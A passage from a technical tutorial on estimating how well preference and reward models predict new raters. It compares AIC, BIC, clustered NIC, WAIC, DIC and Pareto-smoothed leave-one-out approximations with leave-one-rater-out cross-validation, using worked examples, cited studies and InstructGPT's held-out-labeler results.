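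Tests on held-out raters estimate how well a model will do with other people, so by the criterion of Abadie and colleagues they nearly always need clustering by rater. A harder problem is that raters are seldom a random sample of the eventual users. Companies recruit them through contractors or crowdsourcing sites, often in a few countries and with a language test. A clustered standard error describes how much the accuracy would vary if the same kind of recruitment produced a different set of raters. It doesn't account for systematic differences between those raters and the eventual users, so recruiting more raters from the same source would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the accuracy for users.

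## Which held-out test AIC, BIC and WAIC stand in for

In the running example, leave-one-rater-out takes 20 model fits, while an information criterion takes one. The analyst fits the model to all the data, measures how well it predicts those same data, and adds a penalty, because a model nearly always predicts its training data better than other data. The penalty estimates how much worse the model would do on held-out data. In the most common criteria, the held-out data are single judgments rather than raters, which matters whenever judgments by the same person resemble each other.

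### AIC and leaving out one judgment

Information criteria use the deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood, or twice the total log loss. Lower values are better. If L is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values and p is the number of parameters, Akaike's information criterion is

AIC = −2L + 2p

In 1977 Stone proved that AIC becomes equivalent to leave-one-observation-out cross-validation as the number of observations grows. In *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024) restate his conditions that the observations must be independent and identically distributed and the model must have the correct form.

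The reasoning behind the proof shows where clustering matters. Each judgment has a gradient, which lists how fast the judgment's log probability changes as each parameter increases.

1. Fit the model to all judgments. At the best fit, the gradients add up to zero.
2. Remove one judgment. The other gradients no longer cancel, so the best-fitting parameters shift, in a direction that makes the missing judgment less probable.
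3. Work out how much the log probability of the missing judgment falls. To a good approximation, the fall is the square of its gradient divided by the curvature of the log-likelihood.
4. Repeat for every judgment and add up the falls.

With several parameters, the total is trace(J⁻¹K), the sum of the diagonal entries of J⁻¹K, where J and K are square matrices with a row and a column for each parameter. J is the average curvature, which measures how sharply the log probability of a judgment drops as the parameters move away from their best values. When the curvature is high, the data determine the parameters precisely, so removing one judgment hardly moves them. K is the covariance matrix of the gradients and measures how much they vary from judgment to judgment. With one parameter, the expression is K/J.

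Adding twice this total to the deviance gives the Network Information Criterion:

NIC = −2L + 2 trace(J⁻¹K)

If the model is correct, J equals K and the trace equals p, so NIC equals AIC. If the model has the wrong form, NIC approximates leaving out single observations better than AIC does.

### Summing the gradients by rater

The same steps work when the analyst removes a whole rater. The parameters then shift in response to the sum of her 50 gradients. Qiu and colleagues use this idea to approximate leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation. Their clustered NIC sums the gradients within each cluster, multiplies each sum by itself, and adds the products across clusters to form K. As with the clustered standard error, K grows when a rater's gradients tend to have the same sign.

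The theory concerns the choices a model is fitted to predict, not whether its predictions were correct, so the outcome in the running example is now whether the rater chose the longer of the two answers. Suppose raters did so in 600 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the intraclass correlation is still 0.05. The simplest model has only an intercept and gives every rater a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer.

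The gradient of a judgment is then 0.4 if the rater chose the longer answer and −0.6 if she did not. The average squared gradient is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and the curvature is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. K/J is therefore 1, and both AIC and the ordinary NIC add a penalty of 2. NIC corrects for a model of the wrong form, but its K is still calculated as if the judgments were independent.

When the gradients are summed by rater, the variance of each total is 50 × 0.24 × 3.45, where 3.45 is the design effect. K/J is then 3.45 and the penalty becomes 6.9. With a deviance of 1,346.0, AIC is 1,348.0 and the clustered NIC is 1,352.9. Leaving out one rater at a time would give about 1,353.1 on average, so the clustered NIC is close and AIC is about 5 too low. That gap is only 0.0025 in log loss per judgment, but it grows with every parameter that describes raters.

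With 20 raters, the clustered penalty computed from data would average about 6.6 rather than 6.9, the same shortfall as in the clustered standard error. Qiu and colleagues warn that their approximation becomes less accurate in small samples and suggest that it needs a correction for them.

The shortfall is extreme if the analyst gives every rater a separate intercept as an ordinary parameter. Each rater's gradients then add up to exactly zero, so the clustered penalty is zero too, even though the model has no intercept for a new rater. The clustered NIC is for models that leave out differences between clusters, and Qiu and colleagues use it that way.

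### BIC and its sample size

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2p with p ln(n), where n is the sample size. It is meant to find the candidate model most probable given the data, so it does not stand in for either kind of held-out test.

With clustered data, it is also unclear what n should be in BIC's penalty of log n per parameter. For 1,000 judgments from 20 raters, the penalty is 6.9 if n is the number of judgments and 3.0 if it is the number of raters. The logarithm reflects how quickly information about a parameter accumulates. If the model allows for differences between raters, no single n suits every parameter, because information about the effect of a rater's age accumulates mainly with the number of raters, while information about the effect of showing the longer answer first accumulates with the number of judgments.

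Qiu and colleagues worry that BIC will reject reasonable models just because each cluster has supplied more observations. That can happen with a predictor that varies within raters, such as the order of the answers. If order affects everyone equally and each rater sees both orders equally often, the appropriate penalty for predicting new raters stays close to 2 per parameter, while BIC's penalty keeps growing as observations are added. For traits of the raters themselves, BIC's penalty can be too small.

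### How often a useless trait gets into the model

Suppose an analyst considers adding a trait unrelated to length preferences, such as whether the rater was born in an odd-numbered month. Ten of the 20 raters were. The analyst fits the model with and without the trait and keeps the version with the lower criterion value.

By chance, the two groups of raters will differ in how often they chose the longer answer, so the larger model will fit a little better. Twice the gain in log-likelihood is roughly the squared difference between the groups divided by the variance that this difference would have if all judgments were independent. With independent judgments, that ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. But the trait is constant within each rater, so clustering multiplies the true variance by 3.45, and the ratio is roughly 3.45 times a chi-squared variable.

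AIC favours the trait if twice the gain exceeds 2. With independent judgments, this happens 16% of the time. With clustering, the chi-squared variable needs to exceed only 2/3.45, or 0.58, which happens 45% of the time.

| Criterion | Penalty for the trait | Inclusion rate, independent judgments | Inclusion rate, clustered judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 16% | 45% |
| BIC, n = 1,000 judgments | 6.9 | 0.9% | 16% |
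| BIC, n = 20 raters | 3.0 | 8% | 35% |
| Clustered NIC | 2 × design effect | 16% | 16% |

The calculation assumes that every rater gives the same number of judgments, that the sample is large, and that the likelihood treats judgments as independent. The last row also assumes that the analyst can estimate K accurately. With 20 raters in two groups of ten, the clustered NIC would include the trait about 22% of the time, and exact leave-one-rater-out about 17%. Leave-one-rater-out estimates prediction error and is not a significance test, and one useless parameter usually does little harm to predictions.

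BIC with n = 1,000 matches the clustered NIC only because ln(1,000), which is 6.91, happens to be close to twice the design effect, which is 6.90. Qiu and colleagues also attribute BIC's occasional accuracy to such coincidences. If the same 20 raters gave 500 judgments each, the design effect would rise to about 26 and the clustered penalty to 52, but BIC's penalty only to 9.2. AIC would then include the useless trait 78% of the time and BIC 55%. Collecting more judgments from the same people makes both criteria less reliable for choosing rater traits.

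Under the conditions above, AIC remains adequate for a predictor that varies within raters. If answer order had no effect, AIC would still include an indicator for it about 15% of the time. But if order affects some raters much more than others, the gradients for that predictor are again correlated within raters, and AIC's penalty is too small.

The 45% is also not an error if the model only has to predict these 20 people's choices. If the raters with birthdays in odd-numbered months happen to prefer longer answers, the trait helps predict their next choices. AIC correctly reflects that improvement, which disappears with new raters.

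### Models that include rater effects

The analyst can also put the clustering into the model itself. A logistic regression with a rater intercept gives rater j a deviation u_j from the average tendency a:

P(rater j chooses the longer answer) = π(u_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + u_j)))

The deviations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a τ of about 0.48. A model like this has two likelihoods. If rater j chose the longer answer k times out of 50, her contribution to the conditional likelihood is

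π(u_j)^k × (1 − π(u_j))^(50 − k)

which depends on her own deviation. Her contribution to the marginal likelihood averages over the deviations that people in the population might have:

∫ π(u)^k × (1 − π(u))^(50 − k) × φ(u) du

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution of deviations. The full likelihood multiplies these contributions over all 20 raters.

Suppose one rater chose the longer answer 40 times out of 50. Using her estimated deviation, the model predicts about a 74% chance that she will do so again. This is less than her observed 80% because the model pulls estimates for individuals towards the average. For a new rater, whose deviation is unknown, it predicts 60%. The conditional likelihood suits predictions for raters already in the data, and the marginal likelihood suits predictions for new raters.

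Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, work out what this choice means for WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion. WAIC needs a Bayesian fit, which produces a few thousand draws, each a set of parameter values that is plausible given the data. The analyst computes the probability of every data point under every draw and then

1. averages the probabilities of each data point over the draws, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results;
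2. calculates how much the log probability of each data point varies across draws, and adds up these variances as a penalty;
3. subtracts the penalty from the first sum and multiplies by −2.

The variances act as an effective number of parameters. Watanabe, who introduced the criterion, proved that it is asymptotically equivalent to Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation. But the formula doesn't determine what counts as a data point. In the conditional version, a data point is a single judgment, given the rater's deviation. In the marginal version, it has to be a rater's whole set of judgments, because her judgments are no longer independent after averaging over u. In the example, a new rater chooses the longer answer twice in a row with probability 0.372, whereas independent judgments would give 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

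Merkle and colleagues conclude that conditional WAIC corresponds to leaving out one judgment and marginal WAIC to leaving out one rater. The correspondence is weaker for conditional WAIC because Watanabe's proof requires identically distributed observations and a fixed number of parameters. Conditional on the rater deviations, different raters' judgments have different distributions, and each new rater adds a parameter.

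The two versions also test different parts of the model. When the analyst leaves out one judgment, the rater's other 49 already show what she tends to do, so adding her age to the model changes the prediction little. But if the analyst leaves out the whole rater, her age may be the only information about her. Conditional WAIC can therefore miss the value of a trait that would considerably improve predictions for new raters.

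Marginal WAIC scores the joint probability of all 50 judgments by a new rater, while the grouped cross-validation described earlier scores each comparison separately. The joint probability is the probability of her first judgment, times that of her second given the first, and so on, so the model in effect adapts to her. For the rater with 40 long choices out of 50, predicting 60% every time gives a total log loss of 29.6, while the joint probability gives 26.9. An analyst who wants to know how well the model predicts a new rater before seeing any of her judgments should score each judgment separately.

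### Which version the software reports

Merkle and colleagues found that users of BUGS, JAGS and Stan, three general programs for Bayesian modelling, typically get criteria based on the conditional likelihood, which is easier to compute because the program already has draws of every rater's deviation. Users of blavaan and Mplus, which specialise in latent-variable models, get the marginal version. Many researchers accept the default. An analyst who fits the rater-intercept model in Stan and reports its WAIC has therefore usually estimated performance on known raters, whatever the model's intended use.

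Most software that fits mixed-effects models by maximum likelihood uses the marginal likelihood, so its AIC accounts for the rater effects. Stone's argument then applies with raters as the independent units, if there are many raters. In the running example, selecting models by this AIC would include the useless trait about 19% of the time instead of 45%.

The deviance information criterion, DIC, raises the same issue. It is the deviance at the average of the draws plus twice an effective number of parameters. That number is the average deviance over the draws minus the deviance at their average. Merkle and colleagues recommend the marginal version here too, partly because the conditional penalty becomes a poor approximation when the number of parameters grows with the sample.

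DIC can also fail because it relies on averaged parameter values. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, give the example of factor models, where the data cannot determine the sign of a factor. A preference model that places raters on an unnamed dimension of taste has the same problem, since reversing the dimension leaves all predictions unchanged. If some posterior draws use one direction and some the other, their average lies near zero and describes neither. In simulated factor analyses, the effective number of parameters was negative in 89% of datasets. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh propose using the average deviance across draws plus half its variance, which avoids averaging the parameters and is asymptotically equivalent to WAIC.

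Their version also covers models with random effects for crossed raters and prompts. WAIC cannot handle this case because averaging over all these effects leaves no independent data points. Merkle and colleagues describe one alternative for test items, which averages over the people but keeps the estimated item effects. With preference data, this would estimate performance for new raters on the same prompts.

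### Removing a rater without refitting

Bayesian analysts often approximate leave-one-out cross-validation directly by importance sampling instead of using WAIC. They fit the model to all the data and draw parameter values from the posterior. To imitate a fit without a particular data point, they weight each draw by one divided by the probability of that point under the draw. Draws that predicted the point poorly then count for more, which undoes the point's influence on the fit.

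The method breaks down if a few draws have enormous weights. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, stabilise it with Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS). They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 20% of the weights, replace these weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution, and cap any that are still extreme.

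The shape parameter of the fitted distribution, k, indicates when the estimate may be unreliable. Below 0.5, the raw weights have a finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite, and above 1 even the mean does not exist. In practice, Vehtari and colleagues found good performance up to about 0.7. Above that, they recommend refitting without the data point in question, switching to k-fold cross-validation (where k is the number of folds), or using a more robust model. The check for WAIC is cruder. Based on their simulations, WAIC seems unreliable if the log probability of any data point has a variance above 0.4 across draws.

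Reweighting is seldom unreliable when one judgment out of 1,000 is removed, but it often is when a whole rater is removed. For the rater who chose the longer answer 40 times out of 50, the full fit's draws of her deviation have a mean of about 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.27. Without her data, her deviation follows the population distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Half of that distribution lies below zero, but fewer than 1% of the full fit's draws do, so reweighting has to represent half the distribution with those few draws.

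Riha (2025), in *Approximating leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, shows the problem on data much like the running example. Twenty people each gave 24 answers to a questionnaire about verbal aggression, and the model had three effects per person. Every k was below 0.7 when Riha left out single answers, but all 20 values were above 0.7, and half were above 1, when she left out all of a person's answers at once.

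The total log loss was 376.0 with single answers left out and 401.4 when Riha refitted the model without each person in turn. The standard error rose from 15.5 to 27.1 because the second calculation treats the 20 people, rather than the 480 answers, as the independent units.

The remedy is to average over the person's effects before computing the weights. For each draw of the shared parameters, the analyst calculates the marginal likelihood of that person's answers. The weights then depend only on the shared parameters, which change much less when one person out of 20 is missing. Several methods can do the averaging:

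- Numerical quadrature evaluates the integral at selected points. It works well for a single rater intercept. Merkle and colleagues needed 11 points and about 90 seconds per model for 316 people.
- Simple Monte Carlo draws possible effects from the population distribution and averages the resulting likelihoods.
- The Laplace approximation replaces the function inside the integral with a normal curve around its peak.
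- Bridge sampling combines draws from two distributions to estimate the integral. It is accurate but needs an extra simulation for each person and each draw in Riha's implementation.

In Riha's example, bridge sampling gave a log loss of 400.6 with no warnings, and the Laplace approximation gave 400.9 with warnings for three people. Both are close to the 401.4 from refitting. In a 2026 poster, *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, Jedhoff, Riha and colleagues compared the methods on all 316 people in the dataset. With three effects per person, simple Monte Carlo followed by PSIS was accurate and needed the least computation. With seven effects it failed, and the Laplace approximation with PSIS was the best choice. A preference model that gives each rater separate tastes for length, tone, detail and several other qualities would be closer to the seven-effect case.

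### Why the criteria do not suit neural reward models

These approximations suit small statistical models, such as a regression of choices on length, tone and a few rater traits. A neural reward model violates their assumptions in several ways.

The parameter count is the most obvious problem. AIC's penalty for a model with a billion parameters would be 2 billion. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 comparisons has a deviance of 1,386, so it would have a lower AIC than any network of that size, however well the network predicted new raters.

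Replacing the count with trace(J⁻¹K) does not solve this, because J has no inverse in a large network. Many different parameter settings give the same predictions, so the log-likelihood is flat in some directions. Statisticians call such models singular. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) explains that the usual large-sample theory does not hold for these models, which include overparameterised models in general.

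Developers often stop training early, before the network fits its training data as closely as it can, because further training would make it worse on new data. The gradients then do not add up to zero, so the first step of the derivation fails. The number of parameters also overstates how far the network has adapted to the data. The derivation assumes that removing a rater and retraining would shift the parameters only slightly, but they might change considerably.

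In theory, WAIC can handle singular models. But it needs draws from the posterior distribution of the parameters, and training a reward model normally produces a single set of parameter values. The marginal version also needs a distribution of rater effects, which an ordinary reward model does not have.

A developer can still use the criteria for a small model fitted on top of a network. If a network trained on other people's judgments supplies ten fixed features of each response, a logistic regression on the differences in those features has ten parameters. The clustered NIC or marginal WAIC can then estimate how well the regression would predict new raters. If the same raters' judgments were also used to train the features, the penalty would not account for that earlier fitting.

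### When an information criterion is the better choice

For small models, speed can be the deciding reason to use an information criterion instead of cross-validation. Qiu and colleagues developed the clustered NIC for medical datasets with more than a million rows and thousands of candidate predictors. With 200 candidate regressions and 20 raters, an analyst would need 200 fits to compute the criterion, compared with 4,000 to leave out each rater in turn.

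The criteria also use all the data, which avoids the slight pessimism of five-fold grouped cross-validation. AIC and the clustered NIC involve no random folds, so two analysts with the same model and data get the same value. But the criteria's penalty is an approximation. Gelman and colleagues point out that such adjustments, like cross-validation, are correct at best on average, not necessarily in a given case.

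When the target is a fixed group of known raters, leaving out single judgments is the right test, and AIC or conditional WAIC can stand in for it. Aki Vehtari's *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* gives the example of a poll covering every US state. New states are unlikely to appear, so it makes sense to test how well the model predicts the next respondent in a known state. The same applies to a company that wants to predict the future judgments of its own 40 contractors, perhaps to spot careless work. When there is no specific prediction task, Vehtari suggests leaving out single observations and whole groups in separate tests, because the first mainly tests the model of individual groups and the second mainly tests the model of the population.

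## Simulations and data analyses that compare the criteria with leaving out whole raters

In theory, AIC is too optimistic when a model has to predict new raters, and the clustered NIC and marginal WAIC are not. Researchers have checked these claims by comparing the criteria with the results of leaving out whole groups of observations. Their data are simulated or come from hospitals, psychological tests, laboratory animals and disease records. None are judgments of AI responses, so the results show how the criteria behave but not how large the errors would be for preference data.

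### Simulated clusters

Qiu and colleagues simulated 50 clusters with 2, 10, 50, 100 or 150 observations each and 5 to 10 predictors. In preference data, a cluster would be a rater, and a predictor might be the difference in length between two answers. The effects of 80% of the predictors differed between clusters, as if length mattered more to some raters than to others. For each condition, they generated 100 datasets, fitted ordinary linear or logistic regressions that ignored the clusters, and compared the criteria with the deviance from leaving out one cluster at a time.

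Qiu and colleagues measure error as the criterion minus the leave-one-cluster-out deviance, divided by the number of observations. In the running example, AIC's error would be −0.005. They plot the errors without tabulating them, but the ranking is clear. The clustered NIC had a smaller error than AIC in every main condition, and a smaller one than BIC in nearly all. Stronger clustering reduced the accuracy of AIC and BIC but not of the clustered NIC. All the criteria were less accurate with only two observations per cluster.

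BIC occasionally did as well as the clustered NIC, and a rough calculation shows when to expect this. In a linear regression, an observation's gradient is proportional to its residual times the predictor. If a predictor has an unusually strong effect in one cluster, this product tends to be positive for all the cluster's observations, so their sum is large. For a normally distributed predictor, the clustered penalty is about 2 × (1 + (n + 1)s), where n is the number of observations per cluster and s is the share of the residual variance that comes from differences in that predictor's effect. For a predictor that is always 1 or −1, such as answer order, the penalty is about 2 × (1 + (n − 1)s), which is twice the usual design effect.

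With four equally variable predictors and little other noise, s is about a quarter. The penalties per parameter for 50 clusters are then:

| Observations per cluster | AIC | BIC | Clustered NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 7.8 | 27.5 |
| 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 77.5 |

BIC's penalty is about right for small clusters and far too low for large ones.

To test model selection, Qiu and colleagues made it easy for the regressions to overfit. They took five predictors and added powers, up to the fifth, of those with varying effects. For each criterion, they built a model one term at a time, always adding the term that lowered the criterion most, and recorded the model size at which the criterion was lowest. When clustering was strong, the clustered NIC chose models of almost the same size as leave-one-cluster-out did, and its set of terms was the closest to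 the leave-one-cluster-out choice. AIC and BIC often stayed flat or kept falling as the models grew, so they were little help in detecting overfitting. With weaker clustering, the clustered NIC was still the most accurate, but AIC was nearly as good and did better than BIC.

Qiu and colleagues also tested harder cases. With only ten clusters, the clustered NIC became less accurate. It still did better than AIC and BIC when clustering was strong, but about the same when it was weak. Unequal cluster sizes had little effect on its accuracy. For rare outcomes, AIC and the clustered NIC were similarly accurate, and both did better than BIC.

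The simulated clusters differ from each other much more than the raters in the running example do. Even in the weakest setting, a predictor's effect on the log odds has a standard deviation of 2.5 between clusters. In a cluster one standard deviation above the average, a one-unit increase in the predictor therefore multiplies the odds by 12 times as much as in the average cluster. In the running example, a rater one standard deviation above the average has only 1.6 times the average rater's odds of choosing the longer answer. With differences that small, AIC's error would be smaller, but it could still matter for raters with hundreds of judgments.

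In the same simulations, mixed-effects regressions predicted new clusters no better than ordinary regressions did and took far longer to fit, over 1,000 times longer for binary outcomes. But Qiu and colleagues predicted new clusters from the average effects, without averaging over how a new cluster might deviate from them, which can make predictions too confident. For example, if raters' log odds have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the average effects give a probability of 88%, but the average probability across raters is about 78%. A mixed-effects model might therefore still have a better log loss if its predictions averaged over the full distribution of rater effects.

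### Deaths in a neonatal unit

Qiu and colleagues then analyzed hospital records of 2,964 infants in the neonatal intensive care unit at the University of Virginia, which contained 65,353 daily observations. They used logistic regression to predict whether an infant would die within the next seven days from characteristics at birth and a daily ten-minute recording of heart rate and blood oxygen. Only 385 of the daily observations were followed by a death within seven days. Leaving out each infant in turn would have taken too long, so they used 100-fold cross-validation and kept all of an infant's records in the same fold.

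The clustered NIC and BIC both stayed close to the cross-validated deviance at every model size and suggested a model of 8 to 15 variables, roughly as cross-validation did. AIC and the ordinary NIC overstated how well larger models perform and suggested using more variables. The clustered NIC and cross-validation chose the same first nine variables in the same order. BIC chose the same nine in a slightly different order, so stopping earlier could have given a different set.

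This analysis supports the clustered NIC over AIC but not over BIC. BIC's penalty was ln(65,353), or 11.1 per parameter, compared with 2 for AIC. For BIC to fit so well, clustering must have multiplied the appropriate penalty by about 5.5 on average. As in the simulations, whether BIC's penalty is close to the appropriate one depends on the number of observations per cluster. When Qiu and colleagues used only the characteristics at birth, with one record per infant, the clustered NIC was identical to AIC, as it should be without clustering, and BIC penalised larger models much too heavily.

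### Conditional and marginal criteria on real data

In one example from Merkle and colleagues, the conditional and marginal versions of DIC lead to choosing different models. The data are the scores of 295 Dutch students from the ethnic majority and minorities on tests of verbal, mathematical and abstract reasoning. Before the tests, experimenters reminded half of the students of ethnic stereotypes about intelligence tests. Merkle and colleagues compared nine models that place increasingly strict limits on how the four resulting groups may differ, and fitted each model ten times.

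| | Conditional DIC | Marginal DIC |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | another score from a known student | the scores of a new student |
| Model preferred | Model 2a, where a stepwise search stops | Model 6, with the lowest value |
| Free parameters, not counting student effects | 31 | 17 |
| Rank of Models 5b and 6 | worst two | best two |

Merkle and colleagues show the DIC values only in graphs. They suspect that conditional DIC generally favors more complex models, because a student's other scores help predict the missing one. The conditional values also varied far more across the ten fits, although each fit met the usual convergence checks. More informative priors greatly reduced this variation, but the two versions still gave different results.

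Their other example uses the answers of all 316 people to the verbal-aggression questionnaire that Riha also analysed. One question was whether they would want to curse if a bus failed to stop for them. The five models differed only in the personal traits they used: a score for how easily the person gets angry, the person's sex, both, both with an interaction, or neither. The two models without the anger score were clearly worse by the marginal criteria, which also gave some support for including both traits without the interaction. The conditional criteria varied too much between runs to rank the models. They failed to show that the anger score helps to predict a new person's answers, though they did not support a different conclusion.

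Conditional WAIC is especially risky when each group has only one observation. Merkle and colleagues examined data on coaching programmes in eight schools, with one estimated effect per school. After they multiplied the effects by four, leave-one-out cross-validation gave 86.0 and marginal WAIC 85.5, but conditional WAIC gave 68.7. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each school's result without any data from that school, while conditional WAIC uses an estimate of the school's effect that is based on the same result. A preference dataset with one judgment per rater would have the same problem.

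### Random, stratified and grouped folds

How data are left out sometimes changes the size of a model's advantage but not the ranking of the models. Vehtari (2019), in *Cross-validation for hierarchical models*, shows this with five weekly weights from each of 30 young rats. He compares three models of growth: one line for all rats, a separate starting level for each rat, and a separate starting level and growth rate for each rat. The last model is best in every test. The table gives the extra total log loss of the two simpler models, with standard errors in parentheses.

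| What Vehtari left out | Separate starting levels only | One line for all rats |
|---|---|---|
| One weight at a time | 22.8 (10.1) | 108.8 (13.8) |
| Random weights, 30 folds | 18.6 (10.1) | 103.6 (14.1) |
| At most one weight per rat in each of 30 folds (stratified) | 20.8 (10.6) | 106.6 (14.4) |
| A whole rat, each weight scored separately | 7.2 (4.0) | 7.5 (4.9) |
| A whole rat, its five weights scored jointly | 19.4 (7.7) | 80.9 (18.8) |

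Random and stratified folds both approximate leaving out one weight at a time, but stratified folds do so more consistently because random folds can remove several weights from one rat at once. In preference data, stratifying by rater would likewise keep most of each rater's judgments in the training set, which is the opposite of what grouping by rater does.

When Vehtari leaves out a whole rat, most of the advantage of individual growth lines disappears, because the model has to predict the new rat's weights from the population alone. Joint scoring restores much of the advantage, because only a model with individual lines can represent that a rat heavy in one week tends to be heavy in the next.

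Vehtari also tests an intermediate task by using each rat's first weight to predict the other four. The extra log loss is then 22.1 for separate starting levels and 49.9 for the single line, again with joint scoring. The first weight serves as an adaptation example. A team deciding whether a personalised reward model is worth the effort could therefore get quite different answers depending on whether it tests on known raters, new raters or new raters after a few judgments.

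Even for leaving out single weights, the PSIS approximation was too optimistic by 2.6 points for the best model, because that model estimates two effects from only five weights per rat. Vehtari corrected this by refitting the model for the problematic observations. He also refitted the models for all the grouped results.

### Leaving out the most informative observations

In some datasets there is no obvious group to leave out. Liu, Van Niekerk and Rue (2025), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent gaussian models*, propose a way to construct groups automatically for a broad class of regression models with normally distributed effects:

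1. Fit the model to all the data and estimate how strongly the underlying predictions for different observations are correlated.
2. For each test observation, rank the others by the absolute size of this correlation.
3. Remove the test observation along with those at the m highest levels of correlation, where the analyst chooses m.
4. Predict only the test observation, then repeat for the next one.

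A fast approximation avoids refitting the model. In simulated data with ten groups of ten observations, it gave almost the same predictions as a very long simulation of the exact calculation. For a model in which groups differ only in their average, m = 1 is enough to remove the whole group.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 127,224 monthly dengue counts from 558 regions of Brazil. They compared twelve models, some using the level of urbanisation and others access to the water supply. When they left out single observations, the best water-access models had an average log loss 0.0002 lower than the urbanisation models. When they left out groups, the urbanisation models were better by at least 0.0005 at m = 2 and at least 0.0014 at m = 4, with a tie at m = 3. These differences are tiny next to an average log loss of more than 3, and Liu and colleagues give no standard errors, so the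 evidence that the ranking reverses is weak.

They conclude that urbanisation seems more useful for predicting an unobserved area or period. However, most of the automatic groups contained observations from the same place and year in nearby months, so other data from the same region stayed in the training set. The test was harder than leaving out single observations, but it didn't measure performance in new regions.

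The same could happen with preference data. In a model with separate rater tastes for length and tone, the automatic method might remove only a rater's judgments of similar responses. If the aim is to predict new raters, it is safer to define the groups by rater, which the software of Liu and colleagues allows. They present the automatic groups as a default for cases without a custom design. (They also associate conditional WAIC with leaving out groups, the reverse of the correspondence that Merkle and colleagues derived.)

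### Choices by people and language models

Studies that model how people and AI systems make choices must also decide what to leave out. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In one task, 45 people played 20 ten-round games with two options. In the other, 31 people played 300 rounds with four options whose average payoffs changed over time. Several commercial language models from 2024 and 2025 played both tasks.

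The most detailed of the three main choice models in the study scores each option by its estimated payoff, plus a bonus for uncertainty about that payoff and another if the player chose the option last time. The probability of choosing an option rises with its score, as in a reward model. Each player has their own parameters, drawn from a distribution for their type of player.

To compare the choice models, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability of each subject's choices using parameters estimated from the other subjects. This is leave-one-rater-out with subjects in place of raters, and it suits their aim of describing people and language models in general. Leaving out single choices could not replace it, since that would mainly test how well each choice model fits the habits of subjects already in the data. No choice model was best for every language model. Zhang and colleagues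 used the three-part model for the main comparison because its predictions were close to the best where another model did better, and using one model throughout makes the parameters comparable. In the task with changing payoffs, the uncertainty bonus was negative for the basic language models, so they tended to avoid options with more uncertain payoffs.

Zhang and colleagues used PSIS to avoid refitting, but it can be unreliable when whole subjects are left out, unless the calculation first averages over each subject's own parameters. Refitting the choice models without a few of the subjects would check the PSIS estimates directly. For the language models, a new subject is another run of the same system under the same settings, so predicting it well is only weak evidence about other language models.

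In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) study how people value their own and others' payoffs. In their game, one player chooses between two ways to pay both players, and the other predicts the choice. The payoffs range from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. Some participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences Stanley and colleagues had set in advance, so the correct answers were known.

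To describe the human choices, Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for the value of a payment, penalizing complexity, and selected one with seven parameters. According to the fitted values, most people care about a stranger's payoff but give their own about nine times as much weight. When each person has separate parameters, a score that penalizes the number of parameters estimates how well the model predicts that person's next choice, as conditional WAIC does. This is the right test for describing the participants or predicting their behaviour in later rounds.

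But Stanley and colleagues also want to describe the distribution of preferences in the population and to supply starting assumptions for future models. These aims require a test on new people, in which the model predicts a person's choices from the distribution of the other participants' parameters. A formula with many parameters could describe the participants well and still predict new people's choices no better than a simpler one. Searching through 526 formulas also makes the chosen one look somewhat better than it is, and a penalty for the number of parameters does not correct for this.

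Their model of the predicting player covers both tasks. Before the first round, the player treats the chooser as a random member of the population. After each choice, the player updates this belief with Bayes' rule, so later predictions depend more on the chooser's past choices. Scoring the first round separately would therefore measure prediction for a new person, and scoring later rounds would measure prediction after adaptation.

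### The missing test on reward-model data

None of these studies compares information criteria with leave-one-rater-out cross-validation on data used to train reward models. Such a comparison would be practical for a small regression on fixed features of the responses. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, it would require 227 refits, one for each annotator.

MultiPref has about 41,800 judgments, or 184 per annotator. If the intraclass correlation for choosing the longer answer were 0.05, as in the running example, and every annotator had given the same number of judgments, the design effect would be about 10. The appropriate penalty for a rater trait would then be about 20, compared with 2 for AIC and 10.6 for BIC. In the comparison, AIC would include a useless trait about 66% of the time, BIC about 31%, and the clustered NIC 16%. These figures depend on the assumed correlation, so the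 first step would be to measure how much the annotators differ.

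## Ordinary reward models tested on new labelers

Information criteria do not suit neural reward models, so testing how well these models predict new people's preferences requires holding people out. OpenAI did this in 2022 with the reward model for InstructGPT. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is a real example of grouped cross-validation on a neural reward model. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower for new labelers, though this difference is harder to interpret than it seems.

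### The five-group experiment

InstructGPT's reward-model data covered about 33,000 training prompts, and most comparisons had a label from only one contractor. The developers split the labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and did the same for every other group, using three random seeds. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the models correctly predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by labelers in the held-out group and 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by labelers in their training groups. (An appendix lists the two figures in the opposite order, which would mean that the models predicted new labelers better. The main text of the preprint is explicit, so this is probably a slip.)

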